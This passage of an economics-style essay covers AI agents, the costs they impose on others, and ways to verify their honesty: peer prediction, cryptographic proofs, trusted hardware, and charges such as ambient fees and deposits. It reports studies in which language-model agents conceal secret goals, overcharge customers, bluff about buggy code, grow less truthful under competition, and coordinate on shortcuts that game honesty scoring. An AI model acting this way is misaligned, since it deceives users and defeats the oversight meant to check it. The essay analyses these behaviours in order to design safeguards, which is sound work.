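| Test | Best other method | Peer scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

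GPQA questions have four options, so even the improved score is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On MMLU, the judges started 20 points apart in accuracy and finished within one point of each other. Some of the gain may therefore come from weak judges adopting the labels of the strongest one, which is useful but isn't the same as making a judge more honest.

All three studies used questions with known answers, which they needed to measure the improvement. None of the models acted for a principal who would profit from a false answer, as a household's agent does.

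### Agreement between copies

Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' mistakes are independent, conditional on the right answer, and justify this by having each judge work separately. But two of their three judges came from the Qwen family, as did the model that wrote the answers. Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, and someone who sees only the reports can't tell whether the judges agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

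Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling makes answers more truthful. Across five benchmarks, polling did not consistently improve on a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. According to *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to describe the same study, the models often agreed because they made the same mistakes. Peer prediction is more sophisticated than polling, but it has no outside evidence to correct an error that everyone shares and expects.

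The households' agents could earn more by sharing a shortcut. Suppose they all run on the same model and, instead of asking their principals whether they woke, check a public traffic feed that shows heavy traffic on half of all nights. If every agent reports "woke" on exactly those nights, any two agents' reports always match for the same night and match half the time for different nights. They then score 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, compared with 0.18 for honest agents. The agents don't need to conspire, because copies with the same instructions may well choose the same shortcut. Using agents from different providers makes this less likely, but they could all still use the traffic feed.

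### The households' claims

People on the street have a stronger reason to give matching answers, because they all want money or fewer vans. Suppose a household receives 0.4 for every night it reports waking. An honest household would claim on half of all nights, so a household that claims every night gains an extra 0.2 per night on average. If all the households do this together, they lose nothing under Prelec's method, because a unanimous group scores zero and an honest group also averages zero.

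Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, they would lose the reward for honest answers if they made false claims, and the operator could raise that reward until it was worth more than the false claims. But the operator would then have to pay each household at least 0.2 per night, or 4 for the whole street, which is as much as the false claims cost it.

The household with the asthmatic child knows that its child's waking has little to do with whether the neighbours wake, so it cannot use the waking to predict their reports. If it thinks a neighbour is as likely to have woken as not, it expects the same payment for either answer in the worked example. Even a small gain from lying is then enough to make it lie. Peer prediction can therefore elicit truthful reports only about the harm that households have in common.

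A city could reduce the incentive to exaggerate by basing each street's charge and compensation on answers from other streets. A household's answers would then not affect its own compensation, and even a small peer prediction reward would give it a reason to answer carefully. The city could post the same questions to households without an agent, and require proof of address to stop anyone from answering twice. Residents across the whole city might still agree to exaggerate, but that is harder to arrange than an agreement among 20 neighbours.

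This would give the city an average, such as 0.4 per household, which it could use to set the courier's charge at 8. The child's household would also count for 0.4, although its true harm is 2.4. A doctor's letter could justify a higher figure for asthma, but a household that simply hates noise has no such letter.

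## Technical proof and agents built to report honestly

A household that hates noise can't prove it with cryptography either. But many reports on the street are about facts and actions, and technology can sometimes make it impossible to lie about those. If a sealed recorder in the van signs a record of the route, nobody has to rely on the agent's report of the detour. A provider could also build agents that tell the truth even when a lie would go unnoticed.

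### Proof of a computation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computer carried out a particular calculation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* how such a proof would expose an owner who secretly replaced an agent's AI model with a cheaper one.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters. When the agent plans a route, the provider's computer turns the whole calculation into equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. AI models mostly add up enormous numbers of products. The checker verifies such a sum without repeating it, by sending random challenges that each halve the remaining problem, so 30 challenges are enough for a billion terms. A provider that cheated would almost certainly fail the check.

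A customer could use this proof to confirm that the advertised model planned the route, without the courier revealing its other customers' addresses. The customer has to trust the cryptography, but not a chip maker or an auditor. The proof covers only what its equations describe, so it wouldn't show whether the van followed the route.

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a data-centre graphics processor needs more than 13 minutes to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), and a written answer takes many passes. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, that proof costs about $0.45, which is too much for a job worth a few cents. Proving is slow partly because AI chips work fastest with short, imprecise numbers, while many proofs need whole numbers about 256 bits long, and the prover has to account for every intermediate value.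 Xia and colleagues also list a far faster system, which proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer reviewed.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a less demanding check. The provider commits to every value in the calculation but reveals only those along one path through the model. Each check therefore covers only a small part of the work, and the proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes another scheme that adds about 1 per cent to a model's running time.

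### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off, so that even the person running the machine can't secretly change the program inside. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent says or does.

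The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into the sealed area, and the hardware records the program's fingerprint. The developer then adds the private agent. For each answer, the hardware signs a document containing that fingerprint and another of the question and answer. A user can check these fingerprints against the published program and the answer received. In simulated attacks, this check caught every change to the guardrail, the signed document or the answer.

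| Method | Extra time for the provider | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof, 7-billion-parameter model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Lighter check along one path | about 6 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds |
| *TensorCommitments*, 13-billion-parameter model | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Trusted hardware, agent with guardrail | 25–38 per cent, plus 0.1 seconds | 5 milliseconds |

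The figures come from different models and machines, so only the large differences are meaningful. Trusted hardware also needs a bigger server. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 a month instead of $7.50. At 1,000 trips a month, the difference adds 13 cents per trip, which a courier could probably afford.

In return, the user has to trust Amazon, whose hardware signed the documents. The AI model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the sealed area, so the user also had to trust the service that supplied it. Even a guardrail that runs exactly as promised can miss unsafe material. The content filter in these tests caught only 54 per cent, and a dishonest developer can study a public filter to find ways past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their method as proof of safety.

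### Signed records and false readings

For the van's route, a signed sensor record is more useful than a proof about the AI model. A tracker in the van holds a secret key and signs its position and the time every few seconds. Anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change to the record. Signing needs very little computing, so most of the cost is in fitting the tracker and making sure nobody has tampered with it.

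A valid signature doesn't make a sensor reading true. Since 2006, new heavy lorries in the European Union have had to carry digital tachographs, which store driving and rest times in signed files. Some drivers have fixed a magnet to the sensor on the gearbox, which makes the device record a rest while the lorry is moving. The file still has a valid signature. A courier could similarly send its tracker round the detour on a bicycle while the van drove down the street, and a zero-knowledge proof computed from the tracker's data would still be valid.

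Somebody therefore has to inspect the device, though much less often than the trips. Suppose a courier makes 300 trips a year and saves 6 on each by moving the tracker. If a yearly inspection always finds the tampering, a penalty above 1,800 deters it. A courier with only 50 to lose is still just as hard to deter, because inspectors would have to check the device every eight trips. A camera at the end of the street would help, since the courier would have to deceive two independent devices. A gap in the record should count against the courier, just as deleted logs should.

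Agents that charge by the amount of computing they use raise a similar problem. Sun and colleagues found that the proof and trusted-hardware systems they examined can establish what a program did or how it was configured, but not how much computing a job used. Establishing that requires a separate meter that records which job and period each reading covers.

Good evidence also has to determine whether the seller gets paid. Sun and colleagues ran staged tests of the ERC-8183 escrow contract on jobs whose results could be checked exactly, including cases where the evaluator misbehaved. When payment depended only on the evaluator's decision, the contract paid for all 12 faulty results and only 8 of 16 correct ones. Requiring an automatic check stopped the faulty payments but still left 8 correct results unpaid, because only the evaluator could start the check. Once sellers could start it too,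 the contract paid for all 16 correct results.

Even a perfect system of this kind would leave out the households' harm. A household's agent could prove that it had calculated 0.4 from its principal's answers, but not that the answers were true. An operator of VCG could prove, without publishing anyone's reports, that it had calculated every bill correctly. That would guard against a cheating operator, but it wouldn't stop two households from each reporting 2.4.

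### Experts with a reason to cheat

An honest agent would be very valuable where its reports can't be checked by measurement. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested how honest LLM agents are in markets for credence goods, services that buyers can't fully judge even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed the expensive repair.

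All the experts and consumers were agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each market, four experts competed for four consumers. A consumer's problem was equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert could tell which. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small ones. Experts set a price for each treatment in advance. A solved problem was worth 10 to the consumer. Consumers who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

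An expert could undertreat a big problem, overtreat a small one, or give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules, which they call institutions:

- With no institution, experts could do all of these things.
- Under "verifiability", consumers could see which treatment they received, so experts couldn't overcharge.
- Under "liability", experts had to solve the problem.

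Liability in this simulation is a rule that prevents experts from undertreating, though they could still overcharge. Nobody sues, pays damages or escapes judgment, so the rule works more like a perfect technical control than the threat of a lawsuit.

Erlei and Meub also varied the experts' objectives. Some experts had to maximise their own payoff, some had to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, some had to maximise the two parties' joint payoff, and some received no objective. They ran every combination of institution and objective in 50 separate single-round markets. The table shows how many consumers bought from an expert.

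| Experts' objective | No institution | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Own payoff | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fairness | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Joint payoff | almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

The consumers weren't good at recognising honest offers. Under verifiability, selfish experts charged an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one. They earned 3 from either, so they had no reason to cheat. Consumers would have earned an average of 3 from an honest expert at those prices, but no consumers went to them. Experts without an objective charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. Consumers could then expect only 1, less than they would have received by staying away, but all of them bought.

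In a second series, the same eight agents met for 16 rounds. Erlei and Meub left out liability, since it had already solved the problem, and ran each condition with and without reputation. With reputation, consumers could recognise an expert who had treated them before but couldn't see how it had treated others. Each condition had 15 markets. The next table gives the results without reputation, first with no institution and then under verifiability. The last row comes from an earlier experiment with people, by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011).

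| Experts' objective | Consumers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Expert's profit per round | Consumer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 77% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 2.04 / 0.69 | 1.61 / 1.33 |
| Own payoff | 67% / 89% | 100% / 97% | 1.31 / 0.54 | 2.50 / 1.93 |
| Fairness | 100% / 94% | 2% / 0% | −0.01 / 0.85 | 5.55 / 4.04 |
| Joint payoff | 100% / 100% | 6% / 3% | −0.82 / 0.31 | 6.23 / 5.56 |
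| People | 73% / 88% | 73% / 53% | 2.36 / 1.96 | 1.21 / 2.18 |

GPT-5.1 cheated more consistently than people did when it was not instructed to consider the consumer. With no institution in place, selfish experts overcharged 99 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for fair ones. A single sentence about fairness or joint payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment, whereas verifiability hardly changed it.

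Reputation had no consistent effect. When experts had no set objective, letting consumers recognise them reduced undertreatment from almost 100 to 87 per cent and raised consumers' earnings per market from 103 to 184. When experts were selfish, it lowered those earnings from 160 to 55, about half of the 102 that consumers would have received by staying away. Consumers kept returning to experts who cheated if their prices were low enough.

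These results come from one model that was instructed to play a participant in an experiment and find a strategy, which may have made cheating seem like part of the game. Honesty was also expensive, because experts that maximised the joint payoff often charged less than their costs. With no institution they lost money, so they would go out of business outside such a simulation.

### Training models to admit the truth

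An owner who can add a sentence about fairness can also delete it, but honesty trained into the model itself is harder for a customer to remove. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

They then gave the model ordinary jobs, each with a secret goal that its instructions told it to conceal. In one, the job was to book flights for a group of visitors, and the secret goal was to use only American Airlines, whatever the price. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The retrained model almost always admitted it and made very few false confessions. Li and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.98 for the retrained model and 0 for the original, on a scale where 1 means no missed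 cases or false alarms.

The retrained model still carried out the secret goal as often as before, so the visitors would still have had expensive tickets. Its confessions also described its instructions, not its actions. Similarly, an inspector could ask a courier's agent whether it had orders to declare diesel vans as electric, but would still need the tracker to find out which vans had driven down the street.

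Training can also teach a model to bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether short programs contained errors. A verdict of "correct" always earned a reward b, because tests can't prove that a program has no errors. A verdict of "buggy" earned r only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability p, honesty about a faulty program earns more than bluffing when

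p × r > b.

This closely resembles the condition for a bond. One coding model found a valid input 73.5 per cent of the time, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Many runs below the threshold ended with the model bluffing about nearly every faulty program, but no run above it did. Some runs just below it recovered, because practice made the model better at finding errors. But when p × r was three times b, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

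When training doesn't reward honesty, a model's honesty can vary by chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 34 and 49 per cent, but admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 per cent of their failures. In another test, changing only how the computer divided up the same calculations moved the share of failures admitted from 19 to 85 per cent.

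Feng and colleagues saw similar variation in how often models used a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", without a rule for when to say it. Once a marker in the prompt determined when to use the phrase, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A provider that wants honest agents should therefore train for honesty explicitly and test every new version, because an update can make an agent less honest without changing its skill. Most of these tests used models far smaller than today's leading ones, although the variation persisted in a model with 32 billion parameters.

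### Honest agents in competition

A provider that knows how to build an honest agent may still be unable to sell it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters each to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, while instructing them to stay truthful. The table shows how often another AI model found false or misleading claims for each of two training methods.

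| Task and model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% |

Competition usually made the models less truthful, but the change in sales was small. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, which El and Zou describe as a 14 per cent rise, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Qwen's pitches became more misleading even though they hardly sold better. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but so few of its descriptions were misleading that this doesn't show lying caused the preference.

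Markets can also favour dishonest agents without any training. In the experiment by Erlei and Meub, all four experts in a market had the same objective, so honest and selfish experts never competed directly. If they did, an honest expert would spend an average of 4 per consumer, because half of the problems need the expensive treatment, while a cheat that always gives the cheap one would spend 2. At a price of 3, the cheat would make a profit of 1 per consumer and the honest expert would lose 1 on average.

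An informed consumer would still prefer the honest expert. Under verifiability, fair experts charged an average of 5.8, which leaves a consumer with 4.2. The cheat solves only half the problems and leaves consumers with an average of 2. But GPT-5.1's consumers mostly looked at the price, so they would probably choose the cheat. The fair experts' higher profits under verifiability (0.85, compared with 0.54 for selfish experts) might therefore disappear as soon as one selfish expert entered the market.

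On the street, even a customer who knows that a courier's agent lies might prefer that courier. If nobody checks the vans, a courier whose agent falsely declares them electric saves 6 per trip. It can cut its price by 3 and still earn 3 more per trip than an honest rival. Its customers get their parcels sooner and for less, while the households bear all of the harm.

The provider may have more to lose than its users do. Suppose it earns 0.5 on each of 1,000 trips per period, which makes its business worth 5,000 at a discount factor of 0.9. On 100 of those trips the van is a diesel, and the courier would pay 1 extra per trip for an agent that hides this. Selling such an agent would bring in 600 per period instead of 500 until somebody exposed it. If exposure ended the business, the provider would earn more by staying honest whenever the chance of exposure was above 2.2 per cent per period.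 Because the agent would lie on 100 trips per period, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery per trip adds up to 9.5 per cent per period.

This works if the provider loses customers when it is exposed. Couriers that bought the agent because it lies won't leave when the lie becomes public, so the provider has to fear someone else, such as a regulator that can fine it or couriers that don't want their names in the news. A courier can also avoid the provider by running a freely available model on its own computers and writing the dishonest instructions itself.

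Honest agents are more likely to succeed if others can verify their honesty. Erlei and Meub describe an earlier experiment by Erlei (2025), in which human experts could let an AI agent make their decisions. When customers could see the agent's objective, experts who cared about their customers won business from selfish ones. Customers knew what they were paying for, so an honest expert could charge enough to cover its costs. When customers couldn't see the objective, they trusted AI experts less than human ones.

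Trusted hardware could provide this visibility between strangers. The agent's objective would have to be in the public program that the hardware fingerprints, and the developer would have to keep contradictory orders out of the private part. The simplest way to ensure this is to publish all the instructions, but many companies would refuse. Even then, the signed document would show only which objective the agent received, so testing would still be necessary to learn how reliably the model follows it.

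### Honest with whom

An agent can be honest with its user and lie to everyone else. Users have good reason to pay for an agent that is honest with them, since they lose money if it misleads them into buying, say, an overpriced flight. Rauba and colleagues distinguish between what an agent conceals about itself before someone hires it and what it does unseen afterwards. Confession training mainly helps with the first problem, by revealing secret goals, and activity logs help with the second.

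An agent that is honest with the other side of a deal is harder to sell. A rule against false statements would stop a delivery agent from calling a diesel van electric, but it wouldn't stop a household's agent from asking for 0.46 when the harm is 0.4, because an asking price isn't a claim about harm. To prevent deals from failing, the agent would have to volunteer the true figure. A courier that knew the figure could offer barely more than 0.4, so the household would do better with an agent that kept quiet. Most people would probably choose that kind of agent for themselves and hope that everyone else's agent disclosed the true figure.

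Honest answers alone don't protect outsiders such as the households, and neither does an unselfish objective that covers only the parties to the deal. An agent that maximised the joint payoff of the courier and the customer, like the kindest experts in the experiment, would drive through. The courier and customer would save 6 between them, while the harm of 8 would fall on households the agent wasn't told to consider.

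A provider could tell its agents to count that harm as well, using an estimate such as 0.4 per household. The agents would then choose the detour even without a charge, but few couriers would volunteer to pay 6 more than rivals with ordinary agents. A city could open the street only to vans whose agents can prove they run with such an objective, but it would have to trust the hardware, test the model and check that the van at the barrier is the one the agent was planning for.

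## Harm caused by many agents together

Checking AI agents one at a time can miss the harm they cause together, such as when they overload a website, flood the people who review submissions, or trade on the same signal at the same moment. Even when the total harm can be measured, it is hard to tell how much each agent caused. Air pollution from traffic poses the same problem. A roadside sensor can measure how dirty the air is after 100 vans have passed, but not how much of the dirt came from each van.

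An early case was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh write that automated trading programs probably made it worse. A program that sells because prices are falling pushes them down further for the others. Hadfield and Koh expect copies of the same AI agent to add to such risks because the copies make the same mistakes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving agents their own currency, so that a crash among them spreads less easily to everyone else. This might contain the damage, but it wouldn't make anyone pay for it.

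### Crawlers on Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that downloads of images, videos and other media used 50 per cent more bandwidth than in January 2024 (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Most of the increase came from programs collecting material for AI models.

Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. When many people read the same article, the Foundation can serve it cheaply from a copy in a data centre near them. Crawlers read everything, including pages that hardly anyone visits, and requests for those pages have to travel to a core data centre, which costs more. The two percentages suggest that a bot's page view creates roughly three and a half times as much of the expensive traffic as a person's.

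When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of one of his debates, which doubled Wikimedia's normal network traffic. Some of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly. Mueller and colleagues say the network should have coped, but crawlers had already used up much of its spare capacity. The owner of any one crawler could truthfully say that the connections would have filled up without that crawler.

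The Foundation can't simply bill each bot's owner. Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that any program can claim to be a well-known company's bot, and that limits on bad behaviour can affect every reuser. Large companies don't always know what they download, because several of their teams may download the same data. Some bots also pose as people. heise online's article *Wikipedia* reports that the Foundation first recorded unusually high visitor numbers in May and June 2025, then improved its detection and reclassified much of the increase as bots.

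It is also debatable how much of this cost the crawlers should bear. A Wikipedia editor, replying to Mueller and colleagues, pointed out that the Foundation had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so crawlers had no cheaper way to get them. Mueller answered that crawlers load pages one by one even when a bulk copy exists.

### Reports to curl

The curl project maintains a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 it began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Stenberg, curl's founder, counts 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards in *The pressure* and an earlier post on his blog. More than 15 per cent of reports used to be correct, but the share fell below 5 per cent in 2025 as people sent in plausible accounts of flaws that AI models had invented. The maintainers had to study each report before rejecting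 it.

The maintainers could see which account had sent a bad report, but this gave them little power over the sender, because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. LWN, a news site about free software, describes a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April the invented flaws had almost disappeared and the share of correct reports was back at 15 to 16 per cent. It isn't clear how much of this change came from ending the rewards, because AI tools were improving during the same months. The maintainers were still busier than ever. By May they were receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of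 2024. Nearly all the reporters used AI, and most of the reports were very good. Developers from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

So honesty did not solve the problem, because each correct report helps the public but also lengthens the queue for a small team. No single reporter is to blame for that. The project stopped accepting reports from 1 July to 3 August. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, notes that only seven arrived in the week after it reopened, one of them correct. That is about the same rate as in May, so people apparently hadn't saved up their findings. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, says the break may have been the project's best decision in a long while. But if the reports not sent during the break were like those of the spring, a month of them would have revealed four or five real flaws, which attackers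 with the same tools could also find.

### Why splitting the bill fails

Suppose ten agents use a small website. Each can reload a page instead of keeping a copy, which saves its principal 1.5 but costs other visitors 2 by slowing the site. The operator can measure the total slowdown but can't tell which agents sent the extra requests.

If the operator splits the damage equally, an extra request earns its sender 1.5 and costs it only 0.2. All ten agents therefore send one, gaining 15 in total and causing damage of 20. Each pays 2 and ends up 0.5 worse off than if none had sent one, but an agent that stops on its own gives up 1.5 to save 0.2.

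No other way of dividing the bill would work. Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), for people who produce something together and whose individual effort nobody can observe. If their shares must always add up to exactly what the team produces, they can't all have a reason to put in the efficient amount of effort. On the website, one extra request causes damage of 2, so the operator may collect only 2 more than before. But the operator doesn't know which agent sent the request, so to deter every possible sender, it must raise each agent's bill by at least 1.5. For ten agents, that comes to at least 15, which is more than the 2 it may collect.

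Under Holmström's solution, the team members receive their full reward only if the whole team performs well, and an outsider keeps the rest if it doesn't. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal objected in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) that the outsider then profits from failure and could bribe one member to cause it. If the outsider were the website's operator, it could cause the failure without a bribe by slowing down its own site. As with VCG, the surplus has to go to somebody who can't affect the charges.

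Hadfield and Koh note that developers can in principle design AI agents that never shirk. This would help a firm that wants all its agents to cooperate. But the ten agents on the website work for ten different principals, and an agent that never shirks sends the extra request because it serves its own principal.

### Charging everyone for all of the damage

Kathleen Segerson applied the same idea to pollution in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988). When fertiliser washes off many farms into a river, an authority can measure the river but not each farm's share. Segerson proposed that every farm pay according to the pollution in the river as a whole, which economists call an ambient charge. In its simplest form, each polluter pays

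t × (x − b),

where x is the measured level of pollution, b is a baseline that the authority sets in advance, and t is the full damage from one more unit. If pollution falls below the baseline, the authority pays the polluters. A farmer who lets one more unit run into the river then pays for all the damage it does, even though every other farmer pays for it too. The authority doesn't have to inspect farms, and the farmers can choose the cheapest way to cut their runoff.

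On the website, each of the ten agents would pay 2 for every extra request, whoever sent it. An agent that sent one to save 1.5 would therefore lose 0.5. But software makes errors, and ten accidental requests would cost the agents 200 in total for damage of 20.

| Rule | What an extra request costs its sender | Does sending it pay? | Collected after ten accidental requests | Collected if nobody sends any |
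|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.2 | yes | 20 | 0 |
| Full damage, no baseline | 2 | no | 200 | 0 |
| Full damage above a baseline of 18 | 2 | no | 20 | −180 |

Without a baseline, an agent that sent no extra requests owes the same 20 as the one that sent them all. If this happens regularly, a careful agent whose business is worth 15 has to leave the market, while a careless one whose business is worth 30 stays. The overcharge also grows with the number of agents. If 10,000 agents used the site, the charges for a single accidental request would total 20,000.

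If accidents usually cause damage of 20, subtracting a baseline of 18 from each agent's bill makes each agent pay 2 on average, and the operator collects exactly the cost of the damage. The charge for one more request is still 2. But when damage falls below 18, the operator has to pay every agent on its list, including agents that never use the site. A single party could register 50 idle identities and collect 18 for each in a period with no damage. To prevent this, the operator would need to know who is behind every agent, even though it no longer needs to know what each agent did.

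Agents can also exploit the baseline together. Suppose ten requests are each worth 5 to their senders and each cause damage of 2, so the agents ought to send them. If they do, they gain 50 and pay 20 in total. If they agree to send none, they lose the 50, but the operator pays them 180. The site is then almost empty, and useful work doesn't get done. The operator could refuse to pay agents for staying below the baseline, but then they could send nine wasteful requests for free.

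Laboratory experiments with people have found both the deterrence and the collusion. John Spraggon (2002) compared several of Segerson's schemes in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*. Charges that rose with every unit brought groups close to the efficient total, but a single large fine for exceeding the limit did not. Some people held back a lot and others hardly at all. François Cochard, Marc Willinger and Anastasios Xepapadeas (2005) had participants harm one another as well as outsiders. A charge without payouts worked well, but one with payouts left people worse off overall than having no policy. When Christian Vossler and colleagues (2006) let participants talk to each other, groups facing a charge with payouts cut pollution by more than was efficient, as the agents in the example would.

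AI agents may be able to collude without communicating. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together. An ambient charge with payouts would also reward agents for learning to coordinate in this way.

Few governments have tried anything similar. Under a 1994 Florida law, farmers south of Lake Okeechobee paid a land tax that could fall if the whole area cut its phosphorus runoff by more than 25 per cent. The area usually beat this target, but the law also required pollution controls on each farm, so the reductions can't be attributed to the tax alone.

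### Groups that know more than the operator

Joint liability makes the members of a group liable for the damage together and leaves them to decide who pays. On its own, it has the same weakness as an equal split. It helps only if the members can find out which agent sent the extra requests and make that agent pay. People in a village may know what their neighbors have done, but agents that happen to visit the same website usually don't know this about each other.

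Group liability may help less than it seems to, even among neighbours. Small lenders in poor countries often make groups of borrowers responsible for one another's debts, hoping the members will monitor each other. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) studies a bank in the Philippines that removed this rule from randomly chosen groups. The groups kept meeting every week, and defaults did not rise over the next three years.

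Careful agents could avoid sharing the bill by proving what they did. If nine of ten agents have records showing they made no extra requests, the operator can charge the tenth the full amount. This gives agents without such records a good reason to start keeping them. The approach works only if the records are tamper-resistant.

### Charging the provider

If a single provider runs all ten agents, it pays 2 for each extra request and no one pays twice. The provider can use its logs to find the faulty agent and repair it. With four providers, equal shares of 0.5 per request would again be too small. Charging each provider the full 2 would bring in 80 for accidental damage of 20, far less than the 200 from ten separate owners.

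This suits AI agents better than farms, because a few large companies supply many of them. But the operator has to know which provider is behind each agent. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule that every agent must be registered to an identifiable person or company legally accountable for it. Even with such a rule, a large company may not know which of its teams sent the traffic. And there is no provider to charge when somebody runs a freely available model at home.

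### A price on each request

If agents pay for each request when they send it, no one needs to know who the sender is. When every extra request costs 2, an agent that splits its requests among ten identities pays the same total as it would under one, and no one else pays for its mistakes. If an accident causes damage of 20, the payments collected also total 20.

The site still has to set the right price. It knows whether it can serve a page from a nearby copy or must fetch it from a core data centre, so it could charge only for pages it has to fetch from the data centre, though it might exaggerate its costs. A bigger difficulty is that Wikipedia exists to give everyone free access, and it can't exempt people from the fee without asking which visitors are people, which bots already lie about. The Wikimedia Foundation instead asks heavy users to pay for a separate service, Wikimedia Enterprise,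 but a crawler can avoid paying by pretending to be thousands of light users.

A sender could also be required to spend computing time. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) that a computer solve a small puzzle before its message is accepted. This avoids handling money, but the computation is wasted, and a visitor with an old phone may wait longer than a crawler in a data centre.

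A refundable deposit on submissions is more selective. Curl paid an average of about $1,150 for each confirmed flaw. If an AI model can write a report for free and the report has a 1 per cent chance of being right, sending it earns $11.50 on average. A $12 deposit, forfeited if the report is wrong, would make sending it unprofitable. A researcher who is right 15 per cent of the time would still expect to gain $162 per report.

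Stenberg considered charging an entrance fee but decided it was better to end the rewards. International payments and refunds create work, and a fee would deter some people with real discoveries. Without rewards, a deposit would have made little sense anyway, because a volunteer who is right 15 per cent of the time would lose about $10 per report on average.

Somebody also has to judge every submission, and the verdict can be disputed. In 2022 curl's maintainers decided that a loop that could run forever was a bug but not a security flaw, and the reporter disagreed. As with bonds, whoever judges the reports shouldn't keep forfeited deposits. Deposits also wouldn't reduce the large number of good reports, since their senders would get the money back. A non-refundable fee would reduce it, but would charge people for helping billions of users. Stenberg would rather have the companies that rely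 on curl pay for more developers.

| Arrangement | Does it stop wasteful requests or submissions? | What somebody still has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient charge | Yes, if agents can pay and don't collude | Total damage, damage per request and who is behind each agent |
| Joint liability | Only if members can trace one another | Total damage and what each member did |
| Charge on the provider | Yes, if each provider pays the full damage | Total damage and which provider runs each agent |
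| Fee per request | Yes | The cost of each kind of request and, if people are exempt, who is a person |
| Deposit per submission | Yes, if reviewers recognise bad work | Whether each submission was good |

### Layoffs and harm between firms

Such charges would be unnecessary if the people affected could bargain over the harm, as Krier hopes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a harm that agents bargaining for one affected group can't resolve. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers then have less to spend, and much of the lost spending would have gone to other firms.

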